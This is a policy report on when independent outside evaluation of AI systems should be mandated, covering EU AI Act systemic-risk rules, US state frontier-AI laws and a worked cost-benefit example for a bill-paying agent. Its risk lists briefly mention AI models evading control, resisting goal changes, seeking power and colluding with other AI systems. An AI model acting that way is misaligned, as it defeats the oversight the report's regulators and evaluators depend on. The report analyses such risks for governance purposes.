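# When independent third-party evaluation of AI systems should be required, and how systemic risk is identified for that purpose

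## What outside evaluation is, and what makes a risk systemic

Outside evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing or review of an AI system by people who do not belong to the organisation that builds or runs it. Outsiders have long inspected cars, food and company accounts, but AI companies have mostly decided whether to allow such evaluation. Legislators in the European Union and some American states have begun to write rules for it only in the last few years.

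A hypothetical company pays bills for other firms using an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. The agent opens a client's mail, matches each invoice to an order and sends the money. The company wrote the software around the agent and rents the underlying language model from a large AI developer. Someone should test whether a criminal could get money out of the agent with a forged invoice. The company's own engineers could do this, as could a client, such as a supermarket chain, before it hands over its accounts, or a laboratory that neither sells nor uses the agent.

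### Who does the testing

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for product certification vocabulary, defines terms for these cases. The engineers' test is a first-party assessment because they work for the organisation that provides the product. The supermarket's is a second-party assessment because the supermarket has an interest in using the product. The laboratory's is a third-party assessment, which requires the assessor to be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the product.

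Under the notes to these definitions, a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even from separate premises and under a different name. An "outside" evaluator is therefore not always a third party. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law are classed as second parties because they stand in for users. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and define impartiality separately as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that depends on fees from one AI developer might be independent in this sense and still have good reason to be lenient. In this report, "independent evaluator" means an outside evaluator who also passes a stated test of freedom from the evaluated organisation's money, management and control. Lawmakers differ on what that test should contain.

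*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between evaluation by the company that builds an AI system and evaluation by third parties. A company's statements about its own product draw on inside knowledge, but readers have reason to discount them because the company wants to ship the product. Third parties are more credible but often see too little to judge the risk. Most disputes about outside evaluation stem from this trade-off, since additional access tends to come with conditions.

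### Testing a system, checking a claim, auditing an organisation

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing properties, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for both. They describe an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance about an organisation's claims or its compliance. Suppose a laboratory examines a company's AI agent that pays invoices. The laboratory evaluates the agent when it gives it a thousand invoices, fifty of them forged, and counts the payments that reach the forgers. It verifies a claim when it checks the payment log to see whether the company has kept its promise that no payment above €10,000 leaves without a human signature. It audits the company when it examines staff, records and controls to find out whether the company meets a law or standard.

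A developer can do well on one kind of outside evaluation and badly on another. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with duties such as publishing and following a safety framework. The auditor's report must cover compliance, deviations, internal controls and method. None of these items requires the auditor to test a model, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could in principle pass.

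Policy debate often treats these activities as one. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses "third-party AI assessment" for all of them and shows how widely they vary. Some proposals call for audits of particular uses. Others would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government would license or designate to assess AI systems against set criteria. Still others would have a government office approve systems before release, or would place embedded evaluators, outsiders with staff-like access, inside AI companies. A rule can also fail because of its scope. According to CDT, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

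### Model, system and deployment

The laboratory also has to know whether it is testing a model or a system. A model is the trained core, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns inputs into outputs. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has a separate category for general-purpose models. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines these as models that show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. A system is, in practice, a model plus the software around it, and it takes inputs and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An agent is one kind of system, though Article 3 does not define the term.

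A deployment is narrower still. It is a particular system put to a particular use, with its tools, permissions, users and safeguards, and much of the danger arises at this level. With a €500 limit on each payment and a person reading the daily list, the bill-paying agent can lose little money on its worst day. Without either safeguard, and with the client's bank log-in, the same model could ruin the client in a day. Evaluators call what changed the model's "affordances", meaning whatever it has to act with, such as tools, permissions, computing power and access to other systems.

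In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude that whether an AI system needs an outside evaluator depends on the context in which it is deployed. The same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the screening may warrant an evaluation. They would also limit each finding to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, so a hospital could not rely on a pass given to a bill-paying agent when judging its own agent.

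Brundage and colleagues instead focus on the developers of the most capable models and leave out companies that only integrate someone else's, because developers control the basic capabilities and an improvement at that level reaches every downstream product. They also want deployment-level assessments, and they add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. Their disagreement with Kalkar and colleagues is therefore less about principle than about where scarce evaluators should go first. The example supports Kalkar and colleagues on at least one point, because nobody could learn from the model alone whether the agent has a payment limit.

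EU law draws a similar distinction between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The AI developer is the provider of the model. The bill-paying company is both the provider and the deployer of the agent, since it runs the agent itself. American state laws use "deploy" differently. In Illinois, it means making one of the most powerful models available to a third party for use or modification, which is what the AI developer does, not the bill-paying company. In this report, "deployer" always means the organisation that uses the system in its work.

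### Three meanings of a risk to the whole

If a forger empties one client's account, the client, the company and their insurers can settle the matter among themselves. The case for requiring outside evaluation is stronger when the harm falls on people who never dealt with the firms involved. Such risks are usually called "systemic", a term with an older meaning in finance.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk as the probability that an entire system breaks down, rather than single parts of it, as evidenced by most or all of the parts moving together. In the textbook example, trouble starts inside the network and spreads through its connections. A bank cannot repay its lenders, so they sell assets to raise cash. The sales push prices down, which leaves other banks that hold the same assets short as well.

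Correlation can make it far more likely that many companies fail at once. Suppose ten bill-paying companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, the chance that all ten companies fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰. If all ten rent the same model and the failure comes from a flaw in it, the chance is one in a hundred. Each company that tests its own agent would find the same 1 per cent in both cases, so someone has to look across companies to see the difference.

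The AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a remote chance of a very grave harm can count. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced such models. This requirement narrows the definition most. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that deals with these risks (the Code, from here on), called it the core of the definition and assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the resulting duties. On a literal reading, the threshold also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that equalled the best in 2024 can fall below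 it by 2026 even if neither the model nor its use has changed.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The last clause requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model to those that use the results. A risk can meet this requirement before it has spread. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and the Code covers how a provider should apply it in practice.

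Carey objects that this replaces a fairly well-documented idea with a speculative one. Financial systemic risk arises within the network of institutions, while the AI Act's version also covers how models interact with society, including the erosion of democratic processes and the entrenchment of inequalities. He also sees a blind spot, and here he seems right. The law recognises systemic risk in models, but the harm comes about through systems, and a system may escape serious oversight unless it belongs to a category that the Act regulates on other grounds. The Code partly addresses this, because providers who sign it agree that their assessments should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to it. But that duty falls on the AI developer, who may not know that the bill-paying company removed its payment limit.

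American state legislators chose a narrower term, "catastrophic risk", and defined it with numerical thresholds. California's wording, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reappears almost unchanged in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois statute. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, or its release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is defined by a compute threshold: its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois borrowed heavily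 from both states and, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, added an annual outside audit, which the other two lack.

The incident must also have one of three causes:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
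- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Three things are excluded: information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. New York also does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, which excludes much of what a financial regulator would worry about.

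The three meanings overlap in places. An autonomous cyberattack by a frontier agent that brought down Europe's payment networks could satisfy them all. Other cases fit only one:

- Forty lenders license the same small credit-scoring program, it misreads a new data feed, and all forty stop lending on the same morning. That is systemic in the financial sense. It falls outside the EU definition because no general-purpose model at the frontier is involved, and outside the American one for want of a frontier model or a listed cause.
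- One of the most advanced models, more persuasive than any before it, shifts voters' opinions a little in each of a hundred million conversations. The EU definition plausibly covers this. No bank fails, and there are no deaths, no lost property and no single incident.
- An American developer uses a new frontier model only in its own offices, and an agent built on it slips its controls and wrecks $1.2 billion of equipment at one factory in Texas. In California's terms that is a catastrophe. It is hard to fit under the EU definition, which has in view models on the market and a chain along which harm can spread, and if the factory's owner can absorb the loss, nothing else in the financial system breaks.

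### High risk is a separate category

EU law also has a category of "high-risk" AI systems, which is largely separate from systemic risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated to October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is high-risk because of its function, either as part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device, or in a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. After amendments in 2026, the rules for the listed uses apply from December 2027 and those for products from August 2028.

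A program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if it runs on a small, old model that poses no systemic risk, and a model with systemic risk can be used to draft emails in a system that is not high-risk. The bill-paying agent is probably in neither category if its model is a year or two behind the best, even if it moves money for thousands of firms.

Legislators who still want testing must decide when an organisation has to bring in an outside evaluator and who may do the work, given that the organisation will usually pay for it. They must also decide how the people who run an agent can tell, before anything goes wrong, that their deployment has crossed the threshold for outside evaluation.

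## Theory and expert opinion on when an outside evaluation should be required

A company that uses an AI agent to pay other firms' bills has reasons to test the agent even if no law requires it. Clients leave a supplier that loses their money, and insurers raise its premiums. A legislator who wants to require an outside evaluation has to show that these pressures are too weak. The usual argument is that the company knows more about the agent than the people at risk do, gains when the agent passes the test, and would bear only part of any damage the agent caused.

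### Why a company may test too little

Kalkar and colleagues draw the point about knowledge from the economist Steven Shavell, who compared liability law with safety regulation in 1983. Businesses that engage in risky activities know more about the risks than outsiders do, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. With AI, this knowledge is often split between two companies. The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model failed in testing, while the bill-paying company knows about its payment limit and last month's complaints. Companies that only use AI rarely know what the developer knows. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside contractor for data from its algorithmic system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete data on time, which hampered the audits.

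A developer's interest in passing can distort its tests even when nobody lies. Suppose an AI agent pays a forged invoice in a test just before release. The engineer may suspect that the test is faulty, rewrite the instructions and run it again. Engineers rarely check a pass as closely, so mistakes that favour release go uncorrected more often than mistakes that count against it.

Harm to others weakens the incentive further. If a forger empties a client's account, the client may be unable to pay its suppliers, who never agreed to rely on an agent and may never learn that one caused their loss. Even if a court holds the company liable, it cannot take more than the company owns. A company with €5 million in assets therefore loses about as much from a €50 million disaster as from a €5 million one.

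Legislators could make the company publish its test results instead. That costs less, and it helps clients who can interpret them. But the company would still choose the tests, and readers could not see the runs it left out. Some of the most useful details cannot be published safely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help people exploit them. Publication also protects only people who can act on the results. A client might read that the agent has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw and buy it anyway, because most of the loss would fall on its suppliers, who cannot cancel the purchase.

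### A rule with numbers

A simple rule brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Require an outside evaluation when

p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

For the bill-paying agent, the symbols and their values might be:

- p is the chance that the agent still has a serious flaw after the company's own testing: 2 per cent.
- q is the added chance that an outsider finds the flaw and the company fixes it, compared with what would have happened anyway: 25 per cent.
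- L is the loss that the fix avoids, whoever would have borne it: €100 million.
- c is the cost of the evaluation, including the time of the company's staff: €150,000.
- f is the chance that the evaluator raises a false alarm about a sound agent: 5 per cent.
- D is the cost of the delay that follows a false alarm: €2 million.

The left side is the expected loss that the evaluation prevents. A flaw must exist, the outsider must find it, and the company must fix it, so the loss is multiplied by the chances of these, which gives 0.02 × 0.25 × €100 million = €500,000. The right side is the expected cost. The company always pays for the evaluation, but a false alarm can delay only an agent with no serious flaw, hence the factor 1 − p. The total is €150,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × €2 million = €248,000. A legislator who counts everybody's losses would therefore require the evaluation.

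Now suppose the company would bear only a fifth of the loss. It then sets L at €20 million, and the benefit to the company falls to €100,000. The cost is still €248,000, so the company declines, even if its managers are careful and honest. With these numbers, a company volunteers only if it would bear about half of the loss or more.

Overconfidence can also lead a company to decline an evaluation. A company that would bear the whole loss, but puts the chance of a serious flaw at 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, expects a benefit of €125,000 from an evaluation that costs about €250,000. In practice, some companies do volunteer, partly because a favourable report can win clients, a benefit the rule leaves out.

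The result depends heavily on the quality of the evaluator. The evaluation costs more than it saves if q falls below about 12 per cent, perhaps because the company withholds its payment logs, or if f rises above about 18 per cent. A legislator who requires evaluations without securing competent evaluators and adequate access could therefore make matters worse.

The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows p or L very precisely for a new agent. If p is 0.2 per cent, the benefit is only €50,000, and if it is 20 per cent, the benefit is €5 million. Informed people might find either value of p reasonable for the same agent. The rule also uses averages, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing €100 billion exactly like a one-in-ten chance of losing €1 million. Most people would pay more to avoid the first, because no company or insurer could cover the loss.

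It also covers one deployment at a time. If ten bill-paying companies rent the same model, a single evaluation of that model could prevent losses at all ten for one fee. For flaws in the model, this favours starting with the developers, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Evaluating the model would not address a missing payment limit in a company's deployment.

### Deciding which uses need an outsider

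Kalkar and colleagues start from how a tool is used rather than from a formula. Before anyone hires an independent verification organisation (IVO), they write, it should be clear whether the tool needs an evaluation in its specific use and whether that evaluation has to come from an IVO. A payment agent inside a bank, for example, may well need testing, but if banking supervisors already examine it competently, another outside evaluation adds little. In other cases the developer's own tests can be enough.

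They want legislators to set the criteria for these decisions and IVOs only to apply them. Otherwise an evaluator's own ideology could determine which risks count. An evaluator that depends on fees also has a financial interest in having more systems evaluated.

The list has seven criteria. Two of them, severity and scale, determine how large the loss could be. Scale here includes how vulnerable the affected people are, so a tool that advises 300 dialysis patients could rank above one that recommends films to three million viewers.

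Reversibility should be considered separately from average loss, because an average doesn't show whether the harm can be undone. When a company can undo a harm, as a bank sometimes can by recalling a payment on the same day, it can learn from small failures after release, so testing beforehand is less useful. The use of sensitive data, another of the criteria, matters largely because a leak of something like a medical file can't be undone.

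Autonomy and contestability affect the chance that somebody else will notice a flaw. A clerk who must approve the payments an agent prepares may spot a forgery, but that check is lost if the agent sends the money itself. People harmed by a decision can expose an error afterward if they have some way to challenge it. Job applicants rejected by a screening program often get no explanation, so the program may repeat a mistake for years without a complaint.

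The remaining criterion is how far existing oversight can assess the system independently. Only this one plainly helps decide whether the evaluator must come from outside, since the other six mostly measure how much is at stake. Kalkar and colleagues do not list the share of the loss that the company would bear or what it would gain from passing. These are the strongest reasons to doubt a company's own tests, and a legislator who adopts the list should probably add them.

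The criteria on the list are also unweighted. An agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised is highly autonomous but nearly harmless, while a program that only advises a judge on bail has no autonomy but could keep an innocent person in jail. One workable reading is that a use must reach a minimum severity before the other criteria matter. Kalkar and colleagues leave that choice to legislators, so two legislatures could apply the same list and require evaluations of very different systems.

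A further difficulty is that an evaluation's findings would hold only for the version examined, so each new version would need a fresh review. One tracker of AI releases puts the average gap between a leading developer's models at about two months. If the bill-paying company adopted every new model, it would need six evaluations a year, costing €900,000 at €150,000 each. A sensible rule would let the evaluator retest only what had changed. Kalkar and colleagues also want verification to continue after deployment, through monitoring of incidents and actual use, because a one-time check becomes outdated.

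### What experts and the public want

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) ordered a study of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what effects it would have. Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones wrote *IVO Study Report* (2026) for the commission, which includes a survey. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses, where the harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was inadequate. They rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms, and rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification.

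These answers fit the criteria of Kalkar and colleagues closely, but they are weaker support than they seem. Smith and colleagues wrote the study at a research centre whose inaugural director is Gabriella Waters, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*, and Waters also co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues. That paper does not give the number of survey respondents either. The two works are best treated as one group's view, with some outside opinion behind it.

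An older survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), reached people closer to the leading AI companies. Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts in companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what developers of very general AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that developers should commission third-party audits of their models before deploying powerful ones. On average, though, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements. They did not have to say what they would give up to get an audit, and a person can think audits are good practice without wanting a law to require them. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because few companies in 2023 gave AI agents access to bank accounts.

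Expert surveys have a more general limit. People who build models know a great deal about how models work, but that does not give them special knowledge of how often a payment agent will fail in a small firm or what the failure will cost the firm's suppliers.

Among public polls, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closest to the question of a mandate. Verasight, a polling company, asked 1,690 American adults how far they supported or opposed requiring AI companies to have independent third parties review their most powerful systems before deployment. It reported that 89 per cent were in favour, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system. Forty-three per cent thought that rules drafted by industry mainly serve the companies,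 while 9 per cent thought they mainly protect the public.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, 86 per cent of Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers even if AI development slowed as a result. The question about outside review included no such trade-off, so the Quinnipiac result is better evidence that people would accept slower development. However, it is weaker evidence that they want outside evaluators, because a legislature can adopt an independent standard and still let each company check its own compliance.

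Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, a 2025 report based on a national poll and focus groups in several states, found that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Fathom promotes IVOs, so it had an interest in the result. A larger problem is that certification is voluntary for companies under Fathom's proposed model, so a positive impression of IVOs does not necessarily mean support for making certification compulsory.

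People's answers also depend on the alternative a pollster offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred required safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. A journalist could therefore report public support for a ban as either 21 or 63 per cent. Verasight named no specific alternative to outside review, and support might well be lower if the alternative were a government inspector or stricter liability for harm.

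Polls like these are good evidence that a legislator who votes for a mandate will meet little public resistance. They are also somewhat relevant to questions of values, such as how much delay people would accept for a lower risk. But the case for a mandate depends less on majority support than on how often outside evaluators find flaws that the company missed, which hardly any respondent can know.

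### Objections to a mandate

The companies' objections appear most plainly in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the lobby register of the German parliament. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Its drafters asked that the Code encourage outside assessment of models with systemic risk instead of requiring it. They pointed out that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. They also wrote that few outsiders can assess such risks at the level of the model, that the science is young, and that nobody has settled how to tell whether an outsider's test is valid. A requirement would therefore use up scarce resources for an uncertain return. Even the encouragement would apply only under three conditions:

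- The model poses additional risks compared with existing ones.
- The provider lacks the internal expertise to assess them.
- The provider can find qualified assessors.

The condition about additional risks is reasonable, since an evaluator would find little in a model that adds no danger. The condition about qualified assessors is hard to dispute on practical grounds, although a provider that does not want an assessor may make little effort to find one.

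The condition about expertise is the weak one because it treats an outside evaluator as a substitute for missing staff. A large provider with excellent biologists and security engineers would never meet it, even if a lot of money depended on a favourable result and the model could harm many people outside the company. Expertise improves a provider's tests, but it does not change what the provider gains from passing them. The provider would also judge for itself whether its expertise was sufficient.

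In the same register, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made the opposite request. In *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), it asked for the Code to require review by qualified and independent third parties, but it did not address the scarcity of evaluators, which is the strongest part of the industry's case. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators are scarce and add that they overlap heavily with the companies' own staff. They recommend phasing in requirements as methods mature. A mandate with a delayed start could ease the shortage, because few people will train for a profession that has no clients. If every company needed an evaluator next month, fees would rise and the quality of the work would fall.

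The Frontier Model Forum is more favorable to outside assessment but would let developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, based on what they expected to be most useful. Part of its argument is that a company's own teams know their systems best and that repeating a full set of tests takes a great deal of time and computing power. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so two properly conducted runs can produce different results. Without common technical standards, it is also hard to compare results from different assessors.

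How much an outside assessor duplicates the developer's work depends on the assessor's task. The Forum distinguishes three tasks: confirming the developer's results, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An assessor who reruns a badly designed test will probably reproduce its error, whereas one who uses a different method may find it. Yet the Forum also reports that repeating the developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems that the company's own experts had overlooked, such as errors in the original testing, biased scoring, or results that change with small alterations to the prompt. By the industry's own account, then, an outsider can add something even when the company is competent.

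The Forum thinks outside assessment is particularly valuable for new kinds of safeguard and for models that approach or have reached a dangerous level of capability. Supporters of a mandate would choose much the same models, but they disagree with the Forum about who should decide. Leaving the decision to developers is a weakness because those that expect a bad result have the least reason to invite an assessor. The advantage is that developers can wait until the model is ready and a suitable assessor is free. A legislator could keep some of this flexibility by specifying which models need an assessment but letting developers choose when to have it done before release.

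False assurance is a more serious objection, because it can make even a free evaluation harmful. Suppose that, on their own, clients would catch 30 per cent of serious flaws. An outside evaluator catches 25 per cent, but the clients, reassured by the certificate, catch only 5 per cent of the flaws the evaluator missed. Together they catch just under 29 per cent, so q is slightly negative in the decision rule.

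Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, rating agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages and investors relied on those ratings. CDT warns that a badly designed system of AI assessment could similarly protect AI companies more than people. This could happen under Connecticut's pilot programme for IVOs, which lets companies that pass use the result as support in civil cases. If a pass makes it harder for victims to win, the company bears a smaller share of the loss and has less reason to be careful.

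As remedies, Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring the evaluator to state what it could not assess and letting it report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right. A client that reads that the evaluator never saw the payment logs is less likely to drop its own checks, but it is unclear how many clients would read that far.

Some critics of mandates prefer stricter liability. If the bill-paying company had to compensate everyone its agent harmed, it would count the full €100 million, and under the decision rule it would hire the evaluator without being required to. Its insurer might also insist on an evaluation. For losses that a company can pay and a court can trace, liability may well be better than a mandate, because the company can choose whatever precaution works best. Liability is much weaker where the damage exceeds the company's assets or nobody can show which system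 caused it.

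## The European rules: identifying systemic risk and engaging outside evaluators

EU legislators imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not require providers to hire outside evaluators.

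That commitment appears only in the Code, which is voluntary. A provider should have an outsider evaluate the model for each systemic risk the provider identifies, unless an exemption applies. A provider that overlooks a risk therefore avoids the outside evaluation of it, so how providers identify risks matters as much as the rule on evaluators.

### How a model comes under the rules

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as updated to July 2026), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

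A provider can estimate this figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and stay below it. Neither model would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York use.

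Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the condition, or of the day the provider learns that it will. The deadline can start early because providers can predict when a model will reach the threshold. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, so low usage would not be a relevant argument. A provider might show, for example, that an inefficient training run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and produced a model far less capable than the current best.

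The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, and the model's capabilities and reach. A model is presumed to have high impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

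For agents, the criterion on capabilities matters most, because it includes autonomy and access to tools. The European Commission states in its guidance on agents that these factors can decide whether it designates a model. A modest model used to run a very large number of agents could therefore come under the rules, but only if the Commission designates it.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Code warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, although the duties were meant for a handful of providers. They proposed a higher threshold, measures of capability alongside compute, and a fast way for providers to contest the presumption. *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble likewise calls for the threshold to change over time and for benchmarks to supplement it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

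### From a long list of risks to a short one

A provider that follows the European Commission's Code starts with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, threats to privacy and economic security, concentration of power, and harm to animals. The provider must also consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

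It then narrows the list by asking what each risk is like. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the legal definition: frontier capabilities, impact on the Union market and spread along the value chain. Six more contribute to the judgment without being necessary:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- Harm can arrive faster than people can respond.
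- One harm can set off others.
- The damage is permanent or very hard to undo.
- A few people or events can do disproportionate harm.

Like the criteria of Kalkar and colleagues, the contributing characteristics have no weights, and no minimum number of them must apply. If many banks relied on one model, one provider might list a risk to economic security because a failure would spread quickly. Another might leave it out because an older model could fail in the same way, so the risk is not specific to frontier models. Both could defend their answers under the Code, but only the first would need an outside evaluator to assess the risk.

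The provider also looks for sources of risk, which include most of the items relevant to agents. The Code doesn't mark which ones these are, so the selection below involves some judgment.

| Source of risk | Items listed | Items that mainly concern agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the model can do | 14 | Working autonomously; planning over long periods; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; using tools; controlling physical systems |
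| Propensities: what the model tends to do | 10 | Disregarding legal duties; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; conflicting or coordinating badly with them |
| Affordances and context | 13 | Access to tools, computing power or infrastructure; ability to run at scale; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI systems |

This is a good list for anyone assessing an agent, but the provider has to complete it and may lack some of the information it needs. A provider can test whether its model uses a banking tool competently, but it may not know how many customers have given the model a bank log-in, or how many have a clerk who checks the payments.

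Four risks need no selection, because every provider that follows the Code must assess them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
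- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Loss of control concerns agents most directly, and an agent can also carry out much of a cyberattack itself. Requiring providers to assess these four risks removes much of their discretion where the possible harm is greatest. But some risks from agents fit none of the four well. If a flaw in one model made thousands of payment agents fail at once, that would not be a cyberattack or a loss of control, since nobody would have attacked anything and people could still switch the agents off. An outside evaluator would examine that possibility in advance only if the provider had added it to its own list of risks.

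### Scenarios, tiers and a margin for error

For each risk on the final list, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal group of average skill using the model to break into a hospital network. The Code calls for an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, which leaves the provider a lot of discretion.

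The provider then tests the model, works out how each scenario might unfold, and estimates its probability and severity. It may express the estimate in figures, such as a range of probabilities and a range of losses in euros, or in a word such as "moderate". Only figures would let anyone compare the expected loss with the cost of an evaluation. But requiring them could mislead people, because nobody has much data on how often a new model will help to cause a disaster, and a made-up percentage looks more reliable than it is.

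To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider sets tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. In the hospital example, a model might reach the lower tier if it can exploit known flaws in unprotected computers, and the upper tier if it can get into a well-defended network without human help.

The provider also needs a safety margin, because a test can understate a model's abilities. Suppose the upper tier begins when the model succeeds in 50 per cent of simulated break-ins. If the provider expects better tools and instructions to add 10 percentage points after release, it should treat the model as having reached that tier at 40 per cent. The margin must also allow for safeguards that fail or that users bypass.

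If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it and reassess before going ahead. The provider chooses the tiers, the margin and the rule for deciding what is acceptable, but must justify these choices to the AI Office. If an outside evaluator reports that a model succeeded in 45 per cent of attempted break-ins, for example, the provider decides whether that rate is too high.

### The trigger and its timing

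Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, adequately qualified independent evaluators assess the model by default, in addition to the provider's own evaluation. They must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through management. They also need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security. The provider explains in a report to the AI Office why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none.

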